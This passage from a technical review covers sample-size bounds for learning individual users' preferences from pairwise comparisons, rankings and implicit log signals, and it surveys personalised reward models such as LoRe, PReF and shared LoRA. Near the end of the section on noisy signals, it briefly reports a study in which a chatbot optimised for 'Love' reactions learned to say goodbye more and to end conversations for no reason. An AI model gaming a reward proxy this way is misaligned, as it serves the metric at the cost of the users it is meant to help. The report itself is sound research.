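A rank-r matrix has r(d1 + d2) − r² free parameters. The upper bound implies that the total number of comparisons should grow in proportion to r(d1 + d2)·log(d1 + d2), which is the number of parameters times a logarithm. Dividing by the number of users gives the comparisons per user:

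m ≈ r · (1 + d2/d1) · log(d1 + d2).

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the comparisons needed to learn the user's own weights. The d2/d1 term is that user's share of the comparisons needed to learn the item scores, which are estimated from all users' comparisons.

The table gives the result for r = 5 and 1,000 items, with all constants set to one. The last column leaves out the logarithm.

| Users | Total comparisons | Comparisons per user | Per user, without the logarithm |
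|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38,500 | 385 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 76,000 | 76 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 512,000 | 51 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 5,820,000 | 58 | 5.05 |

Going from 100 users to 1,000 reduces the number of comparisons per user by four-fifths, because ten times as many people share the work of learning the item scores. Adding more users after that reduces the number only a little, because each user's share of that work is already small. The slight increase between 10,000 and 100,000 users comes from the logarithm in the bound and cannot reflect a real need, since an analyst could always split 100,000 users at random into ten groups of 10,000 and fit each group separately.

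Adding users never reduces the number of comparisons each user must give below the order of r. Even if everybody else's votes revealed the item scores exactly, each user would still have r unknown weights, and only that user's choices carry information about them. Likewise, when the lower bound is written in terms of m, the number of comparisons per user, it is proportional to √(r/m) and does not depend on the number of users.

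A model fitted to one user alone has 999 free parameters, since the 1,000 utilities must sum to zero. The user's comparisons must link all the items, which takes at least 999 comparisons, or about 3,500 if the pairs are random. Fan and colleagues likewise put the requirement for each separate fit at the order of d2 comparisons, ignoring logarithms and other features of the model. Pooling therefore saves many comparisons when r is small and there are many users. With ten users, the formula gives about 3,500 comparisons each, so the bound does not show that pooling so few people helps.

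The table also assumes a target error of E = 1. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/E², because chance errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of observations. With 1,000 users, the 76 comparisons become 304 for an error of 0.5 and 7,600 for an error of 0.1. The number needed for a separate fit grows at the same rate, so the relative advantage of pooling stays the same.

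Visitors to Chatbot Arena averaged fewer than three votes each, which is below r = 5 in this example even without the logarithm. If all five dimensions matter, so few votes cannot place most visitors accurately along all of them.

### With the theorem's own constants

The counts in the table depend on setting the constants to one, and the theorem's actual constants are far larger. Multiplying the 36 and the √2 in the error bound by the 8√2 in λ gives 576. If no utility exceeds 1, then A = 1 + 1/0.105 ≈ 10.5, and the upper bound for at least as many users as items becomes

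E ≤ 6,062 · √( r · log(d1 + d2) / m ).

For r = 5, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, guaranteeing an error of 1 takes about 1.4 billion comparisons per user. That guarantee is worthless because no utility exceeds 1, so estimating every utility as zero achieves the same error without any comparisons. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes 140 billion comparisons per user. Lu and Negahban's earlier proof has an even larger constant, 1,024 instead of 576.

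These numbers also violate the theorem's upper limit on n. With equally likely pairs, n may not exceed the smaller of

4 · (d1·(d2 − 1))^(2/3) · log(d1 + d2) and 64 · max(d1, d2 − 1)² · log(d1 + d2).

For 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the smaller limit is about 304,000 comparisons, or 304 per user. With that many, the theorem guarantees only that the typical error is below about 2,100, even though no utility is larger than 1.

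The limit may be stricter than necessary. The last step of the proof appears to need only one of the two conditions, and Negahban and colleagues use the larger limit when they discuss the theorem. The larger limit would allow about 486,000 comparisons per user, which would lower the guaranteed error to 54. With equal numbers of users and items, the guaranteed error would first fall below the error of an all-zeros estimate at about 2.9 million of each, compared with around 10²³ of each under the limit as printed.

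The constants in the lower bound are just as loose in the other direction. For an error of 0.1, the lower bound is at most about a thousandth of a comparison per user. Taken literally, the two bounds allow the number of comparisons needed per user to be anywhere from almost zero to 140 billion.

The result is therefore a scaling law and does not give a usable count. Whatever the constants, doubling r roughly doubles the required number of comparisons, halving the error quadruples it, and adding users helps until they clearly outnumber the items. The table's counts of 385, 76 and 58 also fall within the printed limits on n, which are about 603, 304 and 99 comparisons per user for the same three cases.

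Lu and Negahban's rescaled error curves support the predicted scaling with matrix size. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues, the error eventually fell in proportion to 1/√n, as predicted, and continued to do so when n exceeded the theorem's limit. They conclude that the limit is probably a by-product of the proof. The real constants must be vastly smaller than the proven ones, since nobody could simulate billions of votes for each user. To estimate how many comparisons a particular product needs, a developer would have to simulate users and items on the intended scale, or measure the error in a pilot and extrapolate with the 1/√n rule.

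### What the guarantee leaves out

E is an average over all users. If it is 0.1 across 1,000 users, the estimated utilities could be exactly right for 990 of them and have a typical error of 1 for the other ten. When α is 1, an error that large is no better than estimating all their utilities as zero. The shrinkage of weak patterns puts people with unusual tastes most at risk of large errors.

The theorem also assumes that each vote comes from a user picked uniformly at random. With an average of 76 votes per user, about 95% of users would then cast between 59 and 93. Real participation is usually much less even, and the same average could come from a few users who voted very often and many who voted once or twice. The pair of items must also be random and independent of the user. This assumption fails if a service uses someone's earlier votes to choose which responses to show them, or if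 users skip comparisons they find hard to decide.

The dependence on the range of utilities also looks like a weakness of the proof. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with A², which is 4.4 million times larger for α = 5 than for α = 1. Negahban and colleagues used α = 5 in their simulations and got useful estimates from a few dozen votes per user. Oh and colleagues varied α in simulated rankings by 50 users of 50 items, with rank 3, and found that the error grew at most linearly with α. If that holds generally, going from α = 1 to α = 5 multiplies the comparisons needed for a fixed error by at most 25. They note that the same exponential dependence on α appears in proofs for simpler models, including the Bradley–Terry model with one shared ranking, and that it is difficult to remove.

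The guarantee covers only the d1 users whose votes were used in the fit. A user who arrives later has no row in the matrix, and how many comparisons it takes to add one is a separate problem.

### Guarantees for a single user

Later theory has made the most progress on the averaging problem, notably through Fan and colleagues' entry-by-entry guarantee. Later theory also covers users who make different numbers of comparisons, provided their rates stay within a constant factor of one another.

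This stronger guarantee requires many more users because its matrix has a column for every pair of items. The bound therefore depends on the number of pairs, D = d2(d2 − 1)/2, instead of the number of items. The number of comparisons per user needed to bound the average error grows in proportion to R·(1 + D/d1), multiplied by the square of the ratio between the strongest and weakest patterns. R is the number of patterns needed to approximate the matrix of choice probabilities. It can be larger than r because the logistic function, which converts utilities to probabilities, is nonlinear. With 1,000 items and 1,000 users, D/d1 is about 500 and makes up nearly all of the factor 1 + D/d1.

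When there are about as many users as pairs, the number of comparisons each user must give depends only logarithmically on the number of users and items. That number grows with R, or with R² if the bound must cover the error in every single utility. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it also shows only how the number scales.

Their confidence intervals come closer to giving a usable number of comparisons, because an interval's width can be calculated from the data. The method uses one step of Newton's method to correct the bias from the penalty, then keeps only the q strongest patterns. The uncertainty about whether a given user prefers one item to another has two sources. The first is the user's own votes, which count for more when they concern pairs similar to this one along the shared dimensions. The second is other users' votes on the same pair, which count for more when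 those users are similar to the given user.

If the patterns are spread evenly over users and pairs, the variance formula of Fan and colleagues simplifies to roughly

(q/ψ) · (1/m + 1/N),

where N is the number of users who compared the pair, and ψ is the typical variance of a vote. Suppose that q is 5, that each user makes 390 comparisons and that 390 users compare each pair. Votes are most informative when ψ is 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.32 and a 95% interval of about ±0.63. Even in this favourable case, the data could barely distinguish a 65% preference from indifference.

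Fan and colleagues used the same sample sizes in a demonstration based on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They took 780 users and 40 videos, and scored each user's interest in a video from 0 to 13 according to how much of it the user watched. They treated these scores as the true utilities and simulated choices from the Bradley–Terry model, with each user comparing about half of the 780 possible pairs of videos. That is nearly ten comparisons per video from every user, far more than people's votes on assistants usually provide.

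From these choices they computed 95% confidence intervals for the videos' ranks, both for the average user and for one user picked at random. The average user's favourite video had an interval containing only rank 1. The individual user also ranked it first, but with an interval from 1 to 8. Another video, which this user ranked joint 13th, had an interval from 2 to 20. The intervals for the user's least favourite videos were narrower, usually spanning five or six ranks. Fan and colleagues report that the individual intervals cover the true ranks, but one of the ten they list runs from 34 to 38 for a video that the user ranked 33rd.

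Personalisation accounts for part of the difference in width, because an average preference draws on 780 people's votes. Confidence intervals are also much easier to construct when all users share one ranking. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) derives them for a broad class of such models, including ones where some items appear in far more comparisons than others. Each item's interval is its estimated score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error depends on that item's own comparisons rather than on a worst case over all items.

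## Rankings, choices from menus and implicit signals

Few users will compare dozens of pairs of responses, so it matters how much a developer can learn from other kinds of choice. Users can rank several responses at once or pick the best one from a menu. They also copy, edit and abandon responses without being asked, and an assistant's logs record this. Negahban and colleagues extend their estimator and bounds to rankings and choices from menus. Logs are harder to use because they often don't show which options the user was choosing between.

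### Rankings of k items

In the MNL model, a ranking is a series of choices in which the user picks the best item on the list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Suppose Ana ranks responses A, B and C, whose utilities for her are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. She puts A first with probability 0.67 and then picks B over C with probability 0.73, so she produces the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

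The estimator makes all users' rankings probable while penalising the nuclear norm, as it does for pairs. The theorem covers d1 users who each rank k randomly drawn items. For a preference matrix of rank r, the typical error in a utility is at most a constant times

exp(6α) · √( r · (d1·log d + d2·(log d)²·(log 2d)⁴) / (k·d1) ).

Here d is the average of d1 and d2, and α is now the largest difference between any two of a user's utilities.

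Apart from logarithmic factors, k·d1 replaces the total number of pairwise comparisons in the earlier bound. A ranking of k items is therefore about as useful as k pairwise comparisons, which reduces the number of rankings needed by about a factor of k. When there are at least as many items as users, a lower bound proportional to √(r·d2/(k·d1)) shows that no estimator can improve on this error bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

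The logarithms are large, though. With 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the factor multiplying d2 is about 159,000. In an earlier version of the theorem by Oh and colleagues, that factor was only (log d)², or about 48. The leading constant is at least 195,000, so this theorem too gives a scaling law but not a usable count.

The proof also needs k to be at least 24. Hardly anyone will rank 24 drafts of an email, so the theorem does not cover the short rankings an assistant could realistically ask for. The proof also draws items with replacement, so a list can contain the same item twice, and the user must then treat the copies as different items.

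### What one observation is worth

A choice from a short list is more informative when its outcome is more uncertain. One rough measure of this uncertainty is the variance of whether the user picks each option, summed over the menu. If the user likes all k options equally, each has probability 1/k and the total is 1 − 1/k. This is 0.5 for two options and never exceeds 1, so by this measure a single choice is worth at most two pairwise votes, however long the menu.

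The value of a full ranking of k items is the sum of the values of its successive choices, which are 1 − 1/k for the first, 1 − 1/(k − 1) for the second, and so on down to 1/2 for the last pair. Dividing this total by 0.5, the value of one pairwise vote, gives the equivalent number of pairwise votes shown in the table.

| Items shown | Best item only | Full ranking | Pairs in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
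| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 45 |
| 24 | 1.9 | 40.4 | 276 |

The value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to k, as in the theorem, and much more slowly than the number of pairs. The value of a single choice from k options barely grows with k. For n single choices from random menus, Negahban and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem, in which the error is at most proportional to √(r·(d1 + d2)·log d / n). The menu size k appears in neither the upper nor the lower bound. They explain that the information in one choice from k options grows at best with the logarithm of k. The single-choice theorem requires a minimum sample size, which is about 820 choices per user for 1,000 users, 1,000 items and α = 1.

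Asking users to pick the best of five drafts gives 60% more information than asking them to pick the better of two, but they have to read two and a half times as much. If users are going to read five drafts anyway, asking them to rank all five is a much better use of their time.

The menu result is a special case of one about bundles, in which a customer picks one item from each of two categories, such as a toothpaste and a toothbrush. The matrix has a row for each toothpaste and a column for each toothbrush, and the sizes of the two menus again do not affect the bound. Negahban and colleagues tried this on 4,704 bakery purchases that paired a drink with a cake, tart, cookie or pastry. The low-rank model generally predicted new purchases better than a model that scored the two items separately, although the two models nearly tied for cookies when training data was plentiful. The matrix contains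 no users, so it does not show who likes which pairs. Adding users would turn it into a three-way array, for which computing the nuclear norm is not feasible.

### Rank breaking

Rank breaking splits a ranking of k items into its k(k − 1)/2 pairs and treats each pair as a separate vote, so software for pairwise votes can process the ranking. The ranking A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C.

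Each pair in a ranking, taken on its own, follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so with enough complete rankings the estimated utilities are correct. But the pairs are not independent. If three items are equally good, independent votes on the three pairs would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a quarter of the time, whereas a ranking never contains one. An analyst who counts a ranking of 24 equally good items as 276 independent votes will report confidence intervals at least 2.6 times too narrow.

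Negahban and colleagues prove a bound for rank breaking that has smaller logarithmic factors and depends less on α, but the bound requires even longer lists, with at least 56 items for 1,000 users and 1,000 items. In their simulations with 50 users and 50 items, rank breaking's error fell at the predicted rate but stayed above that of the method that uses whole rankings. Rank breaking was also slower, because the number of pairs grows with the square of k. On the Jester jokes, the two methods did about equally well.

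Rank breaking, which splits a ranking into pairwise comparisons, can give wrong answers when rankings are incomplete. Suppose Ana's utility for A is 1 higher than for B and 2 higher than for C. If she only names her favourite of the three, splitting her choice into "favourite over each of the others" is safe. She names A about 2.7 times as often as B, which is the right ratio for a utility difference of 1. If she only discards the worst, she discards C 70% of the time and A 5% of the time. Splitting these choices gives about 13 comparisons favouring A over C for every one favouring C over A, which implies a utility difference of 2.6 instead of 2. More data will not correct this error, but a likelihood written for the choice she actually made will.

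### Finding choices in an assistant's logs

To use any of these results, a developer needs to know which options the user had and which one the user chose. Logs vary in how much of this they record.

| Signal | Menu | What counts as chosen | Comparison between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one of two drafts | The two drafts | The picked draft | Yes, if the user read both |
| Regenerating | The first response and a replacement that does not exist yet | Nothing at the time of the click | Only if the user later keeps one of the two |
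| Editing | The draft and the user's own version | The edited version | Yes, but the edited version always wins |
| Copying | Copying the response or leaving it | The copied response | Only if another response was on screen |
| Thumbs-up | Reacting or not reacting | The response with the reaction | Only if the user reacts differently to two responses to the same prompt |
| Abandoning the chat | Continuing or leaving | Leaving | No, because the user may have finished or given up |

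Edits are the most detailed of these signals. If Dev cuts a draft to half its length, he shows that he wanted something different, and specifically something shorter. Liu, Zhang and Choi note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that Gao and colleagues used edits to learn about users' preferences in 2024, and that most methods of this kind suit only particular applications. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, because Dev may like it or may not think it worth his time to fix.

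Copying, reacting and leaving each give a signal about a single response. A model can treat each one as a choice between that response and an outside option of doing nothing. User i then copies response j with probability σ(Θij − ci), where ci is the user's threshold for copying. Copying one response and not another would be some evidence of their relative utilities if the threshold were constant, but it varies with the task, since people have more reason to copy code than a joke.

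### Broken assumptions and their repairs

Choosing menus to suit the user breaks the theorems' assumption of random sampling. It does not by itself bias the MNL likelihood, provided that the model is correct and the log records each menu, because the formula applies to whatever menu the user saw. But it can leave gaps in the data. If the assistant stops offering Dev long drafts after one vote, he never gets a chance to correct a mistaken inference. The usual fix is to randomise a small share of the menus. At 5%, collecting 1,000 random comparisons takes 20,000 menus, and some users will see drafts that suit them badly.

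Exposure weighting uses the rest of the data too. It weights each comparison by the inverse of the probability that the system displayed it, which keeps an approximate model from fitting the most frequently shown pairs at the expense of the others. If half of the possible pairs take up 90% of the displays, the common pairs need a weight of 0.56 and the rare ones a weight of 5 for both halves to count equally. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then 36% of the actual number. The developer therefore needs 2.8 times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many if the common half takes up 99% of displays. Weighting cannot correct for pairs that the system never shows, because there are no comparisons of them to weight.

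A user may not read both drafts even when both are on screen. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot responses. Workers paid most attention to the early part of a response, and some barely read the response. When two responses appeared side by side, workers read the left one faster than the right. If someone picks the left draft without looking at the right one, the log will contain a comparison the user never made, and the only fix is to discard it.

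Position effects are easier to deal with. The system can randomise which draft goes on which side, and the preference model can include a term for position, as Fradkin, Si and Zervas do in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). The term adds only one parameter. Randomisation alone removes most of the bias. For example, if being on the left adds 0.5 to a draft's utility and the true difference is 1, the better draft wins 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right. The average is 72%, close to the correct 73%. But if one model's drafts always appear on the left, the position effect can't be separated from that model's quality.

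Users may also dislike everything on the menu, so the model can include an outside option with a utility of zero. If Ana can choose A, B or neither, she chooses neither 14% of the time. Her rejections then show the level of her utilities relative to the outside option. This adds at most one unknown per user. In the Arena sample that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, 15% of votes were for "both bad". Discarding such votes loses data but does not bias the comparisons, as long as the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds.

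It fails when nearly identical drafts split the vote, as the red and blue buses did. A developer can merge near-duplicates before fitting the model, or use a nested logit model, in which similar responses share part of their random error. Estimating how much they share requires extra parameters and data from menus with different mixes of similar and dissimilar drafts. Showing only two drafts at a time avoids the vote-splitting.

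Voluntary feedback causes more serious problems. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the "Love" reactions that users can add to replies from Meta's chatbot. Users left about one reaction per thousand replies. The reactions clustered in emotional and personal conversations, and often marked a friendly goodbye. A model trained on them therefore learns a lot about how people like to end a chat, but little about how they want practical questions answered, such as those about tax.

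*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem when copying is the signal. A user copies a response only if they like it and are inclined to copy something of that kind. Suppose users like 60% of responses of each kind, and copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational replies they like. Treating uncopied responses as rejected would then be wrong for 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied conversational replies.

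Wang and colleagues separately estimate the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that the user acts on it. Their method is unbiased if it correctly estimates how likely it is that the user liked each uncopied response. However, only the product of the two chances can be determined from copy rates. For example, a user with a 30% copy rate might like 60% of responses and copy 50% of those, or like 50% and copy 60% of those. Separating the two chances requires further assumptions or explicit ratings for a random sample of responses. The experiments used copying simulated from explicit ratings, so they do not show how well the method handles real behaviour.

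### How noisy the signals are

Complaints and corrections in a user's next message are far more common than reactions. Liu and colleagues labelled 108 conversations by hand. In LMSYS, a dataset from Chatbot Arena, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback on the first reply. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 did. Automatic detection was unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it missed 64% of the feedback.

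When a user complains about a reply and the assistant revises it, the two replies can be treated as a comparison, since the user presumably prefers the revision. Liu and colleagues checked this with a reward model. Given both the request and the complaint, the model scored the revised reply higher 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat. Given only the original request, the LMSYS figure fell to 25%. Weak models wrote many of the LMSYS replies and may have failed to fix the problem.

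Training on replies rewritten to address complaints had mixed results. One small model trained this way scored 6.68 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, compared with 6.37 when trained on new replies to randomly chosen LMSYS prompts. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it scored 24.5, compared with 28.9 with the randomly chosen prompts.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation rather than the feedback. They had two models revise 1,000 replies that had drawn real complaints, with and without access to the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a second AI judge compared the two revisions without seeing the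 complaint. It preferred the fixed one just 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

The fix rates are uncertain because they come from an AI judge that agreed only weakly with human labels on real conversations. The 25% fix rate that Liu and colleagues measured without the complaint is weak evidence that users disliked the revised replies, because a judge that doesn't know what the user asked for is a poor check on whether the user got it.

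How complaints are selected matters more for personalisation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed feedback that would not apply to every user asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left 47.9% of the feedback. A developer training one assistant for everybody has reason to discard the rest, but a personalised model needs that feedback most.

Chang and colleagues measured the error rate of an implicit signal more directly, by comparing it with explicit votes on 695 pairs of responses. A model using mouse and gaze data predicted the vote correctly 64% of the time, against 55% for a model using only the text. The 64% is probably a little too high, because they selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test data. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. Mouse movements were especially useful for long responses, which users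 had to scroll through. Adding which of the five most active workers was reading as an input did not improve the model's predictions.

A signal that is easy to predict can still be a poor target for training. A reward model trained on Love reactions predicted how the reaction rate would vary across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to score highly on this model, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. But the share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals. Whether users come back might reflect satisfaction better, but Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

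### The cost of wrong comparisons

Suppose that a fraction ε of inferred comparisons are wrong at random, so that the log sometimes records the opposite of the vote the user would have cast. If the user would pick j over k with probability p, the log shows j winning with probability

q = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p.

An analyst who knows ε can recover p as (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With n comparisons, the observed share of wins has variance q(1 − q)/n. Dividing by 1 − 2ε to recover p multiplies this variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Correct votes would give a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so matching their precision takes

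q(1 − q) / ( (1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) )

times as many comparisons. When the user is indifferent, p and q are both 0.5 and this simplifies to 1/(1 − 2ε)². The same multiple applies to the precision of the utility difference, since p determines it.

| Wrong comparisons | Multiple needed if p = 0.5 | Multiple needed if p = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 36% | 13 | 29 |
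| 42% | 39 | 92 |

The 36% row corresponds to the mouse and gaze data. The 42% row would apply to complaints in LMSYS if the reward model were right every time it preferred the original reply. At 36%, the illustrative figure of 76 comparisons per user, for 1,000 users and 1,000 items, rises to about 970.

Ignoring the errors makes users' preferences look weaker than they are. If the true utility difference is 2 and 20% of comparisons are wrong, a standard fit converges to a difference of about 1, although it still ranks the two responses correctly. To correct for this, the analyst has to estimate the error rate ε by collecting some explicit votes alongside the implicit signal. With 400 votes and an error rate of 36%, the estimate of 1 − 2ε would be 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.05, and more implicit data would not reduce that uncertainty.

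Noisy signals can still be useful because they are plentiful. If users vote on 2% of the pairs they see, each pair displayed yields 0.02 votes on average. Mouse and gaze data collected from every pair, with a 36% error rate, would be worth about 0.08 votes per pair, four times as much as the actual votes.

That advantage depends on the errors being random. People spend longer on long or confusing responses whether or not they like them, so a model that relies on reading time will repeat the same mistake, and more data will make it more confident. Joint estimation does not remove this error. If long responses hold everybody's attention for longer, the error forms a single strong pattern across users, which a nuclear-norm penalty preserves.

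## From a fixed list of items to open-ended responses

The bounds of Negahban and colleagues assume a fixed list of items that many users compare. Dishes, jokes and election candidates fit this assumption, but nearly every response an assistant writes is new, so two users rarely judge the same one.

Suppose that every comparison shows two new responses and each user has given m comparisons. After n comparisons in total, the preference matrix has 2n columns, so d2/d1 equals 2m, and the number of comparisons each user must give becomes r·(1 + 2m)·log(d1 + d2). This is always larger than m, however many comparisons users give, because each comparison adds two columns and only one observation. The matrix also has no column for a response the assistant has not yet written.

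There are too many possible responses to list in advance. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words) gives V^K possible items of K tokens each. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and texts of 100 tokens, that is about 10^450.

### Scoring the text

The usual repair replaces each column with a calculation. A set of r basis functions φ1, …, φr, shared by all users, assigns r scores to any prompt x and response y. The utility of the response to user i is then

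wi1·φ1(x, y) + … + wir·φr(x, y),

where wi1, …, wir are the user weights. In the earlier example the two basis functions were length and warmth. If the assistant writes a sixth response with a length of 0.5 and a warmth of −0.5, its utility is 0.25 for Ana and −0.75 for Ben, although nobody has voted on it.

For any finite list of responses, these utilities still form a matrix of rank r or less, so the low-rank assumption carries over. The open-ended version also assumes that a model can compute each response's scores from its text. The matrix model fits each item's scores freely, so votes can reveal any quality that users care about, whereas a model with basis functions can't learn a quality that its features miss, however many votes it gets.

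Most designs take their features from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The number of features, f, is typically in the thousands.

### What each design shares

LoRe feeds the prompt and response into an existing reward model with frozen parameters and uses the 4,096 numbers in its second-to-last layer as the embedding. A shared matrix A with r rows turns the embedding into r basis scores. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so their personal reward is a weighted average of these scores. Bose and colleagues fit A and all the users' weights together by maximum likelihood. They average the loss within each user before summing across users, so that someone with 100 votes counts no more than someone with four. They choose r from values between 2 and 50 by cross-validation.

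With r = 5 and 1,000 users, A has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 entries and the users have 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 weights, for a total of 25,480 parameters. Separate linear reward models for the same users would have 4.1 million. Increasing the number of users to 10,000 adds 45,000 weights and leaves A the same size. The parameter count does not depend on the number of responses, whereas a rank-5 matrix with a million columns needs five million item scores.

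Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same formula in a method called PReF, but let the weights take either sign and train a small language model to produce the basis scores. As with AltSVM, the problem is not convex, and training from a random start gave unstable results. PReF therefore gets its starting weights and scores from a singular value decomposition of a table of votes, which has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It then refines them by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on the squared weights. Leaving out either these starting values or the penalty made results vary more across ten training runs.

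The starting step brings back part of the original problem, because it needs several users to judge the same pair. Most datasets lack this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the missing votes using language models that simulated users. Once trained, the basis functions can score new responses, as they can in any other design.

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues also has signed weights. It requires an anonymous label showing which votes came from the same person, but no overlap between users. They replace the last layer of a language model with one output per basis function and train the whole network together with the users' weights.

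One of their experiments bears on whether a frozen embedding is good enough. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. One model learned its features from pooled votes and then refitted its final layer to ten votes from each new rater. It predicted no better than a model without personalisation, while the reward-feature model was correct about 70% of the time. Training on pooled votes had apparently left out features on which raters disagreed. LoRe is less prone to this problem because it keeps users' data separate when it learns A, but it cannot recover information that the frozen embedding has lost.

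Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, personalise the reward model's internal parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model with little compute. It freezes a matrix of the model's parameters and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and W. In the shared version, all users share B, and each user i has a personal Wi. The method fits B and every Wi jointly by maximum likelihood. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, so the model can represent more kinds of difference between users.

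The flexibility requires many more parameters per user. For a parameter matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and thin matrices of width 8, each user's Wi has 32,768 entries, whereas LoRe with r = 5 has five numbers per user. The shared matrix B also has 32,768 entries. Separate adaptations would need 65,536 entries per user, so with many users, sharing B cuts the total by only about half.

In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) compute each user's weights from c recorded facts, such as age and education, instead of learning them separately for each user. They estimate a c × f matrix that describes how each fact interacts with each of the f features of a response. Restricting this matrix to rank r splits it into a part that turns the facts into r user weights and a part that turns the features into r basis scores. With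 20 facts, 4,096 features and r = 5, the two parts have 20,580 entries, compared with 81,920 in the unrestricted matrix.

The method splits the votes into two batches. It uses gradient descent on the first batch to find the shared dimensions, then a convex fit on the second to re-estimate the parameters along them. It can predict the preferences of a new user who has never voted, but it predicts the same preferences for any two users with the same recorded facts. If Ana and Ben are both recorded as 40-year-old engineers, it cannot learn that one likes long replies and the other short ones.

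### Which basis the votes identify

Votes depend on the weights and basis functions only through the utilities they produce together, and many combinations produce the same utilities. If W holds the user weights and Φ the basis scores, then

WΦ = (WR⁻¹)(RΦ)

for any invertible r × r matrix R. For example, one could replace length and warmth with their sum and their difference. Ana's weights would change from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), and all her utilities would stay the same.

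The votes can therefore identify only the set of all rewards that the basis functions can produce, and each user's position within it. No number of votes can establish that people "really" judge by length and warmth, and a user's raw weights from two training runs can't be meaningfully compared.

The lack of a unique answer also causes numerical problems. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the scores tended to become very large, and added their penalty on squared weights to prevent this. Lee and colleagues add a term that balances the two factors of their matrix. Rotating the basis changes neither term, so the choice of axes remains arbitrary.

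Researchers often order the axes by how much variation each explains. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for simulated users, then asked GPT-4 to label each axis based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits they had given the simulated users. These labels describe one convenient set of axes, and many other sets are possible.

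### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe's restriction on the weights affects which users it can represent. If weights can be negative, one basis function for length can represent both Ana and Ben. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, and a weight of zero would make Ben indifferent to length.

LoRe can still describe both users if it has another basis function that rewards shortness. The four users in the example then need three functions instead of two. The functions' weights on length and warmth could be (2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (0, 2.5). Ana's preferences are three-quarters of the first function plus a quarter of the second, and Ben's are the reverse. Carla's are half the first and half the third, and Dev's are half the second and half the third.

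In general, one extra function is enough to cover any bounded range of tastes in r dimensions. The weights must sum to one, so there are still only r free numbers to estimate for each user, and the restriction is less limiting than it first appears.

LoRe can represent only users inside the triangle whose corners are the three functions, which limits who can join later. Someone with weights of (−3, 0.5), who dislikes length more strongly than anyone in the training data, falls outside. A larger triangle would include this person and fit the original four users equally well, so non-negative weights do not make the basis unique either.

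### Sample complexity with features

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest counterpart to the matrix bound. (This Park is not the developer of AltSVM.) The paper analyses rewards built from shared basis functions and personal weights, the form that LoRe, PReF and the reward-feature model all use. LoRe has no sample-size theorem of its own, and PReF's theory covers only a new user's weights.

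Unlike the matrix bound, their theorem limits the gap in average utility between the responses of the best possible assistant for a given user and those of an assistant trained on the estimated reward. It also holds for every user at once, whereas the matrix bound covers only an average over users.

When the basis functions are linear in the features, the square of this bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

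r²·f/n + r²/m.

As in the matrix bound, the error from learning what users share (the first term) shrinks as the total number of comparisons n grows, while the error from learning one user's weights shrinks only as m grows. The number of features f replaces the matrix bound's number of items.

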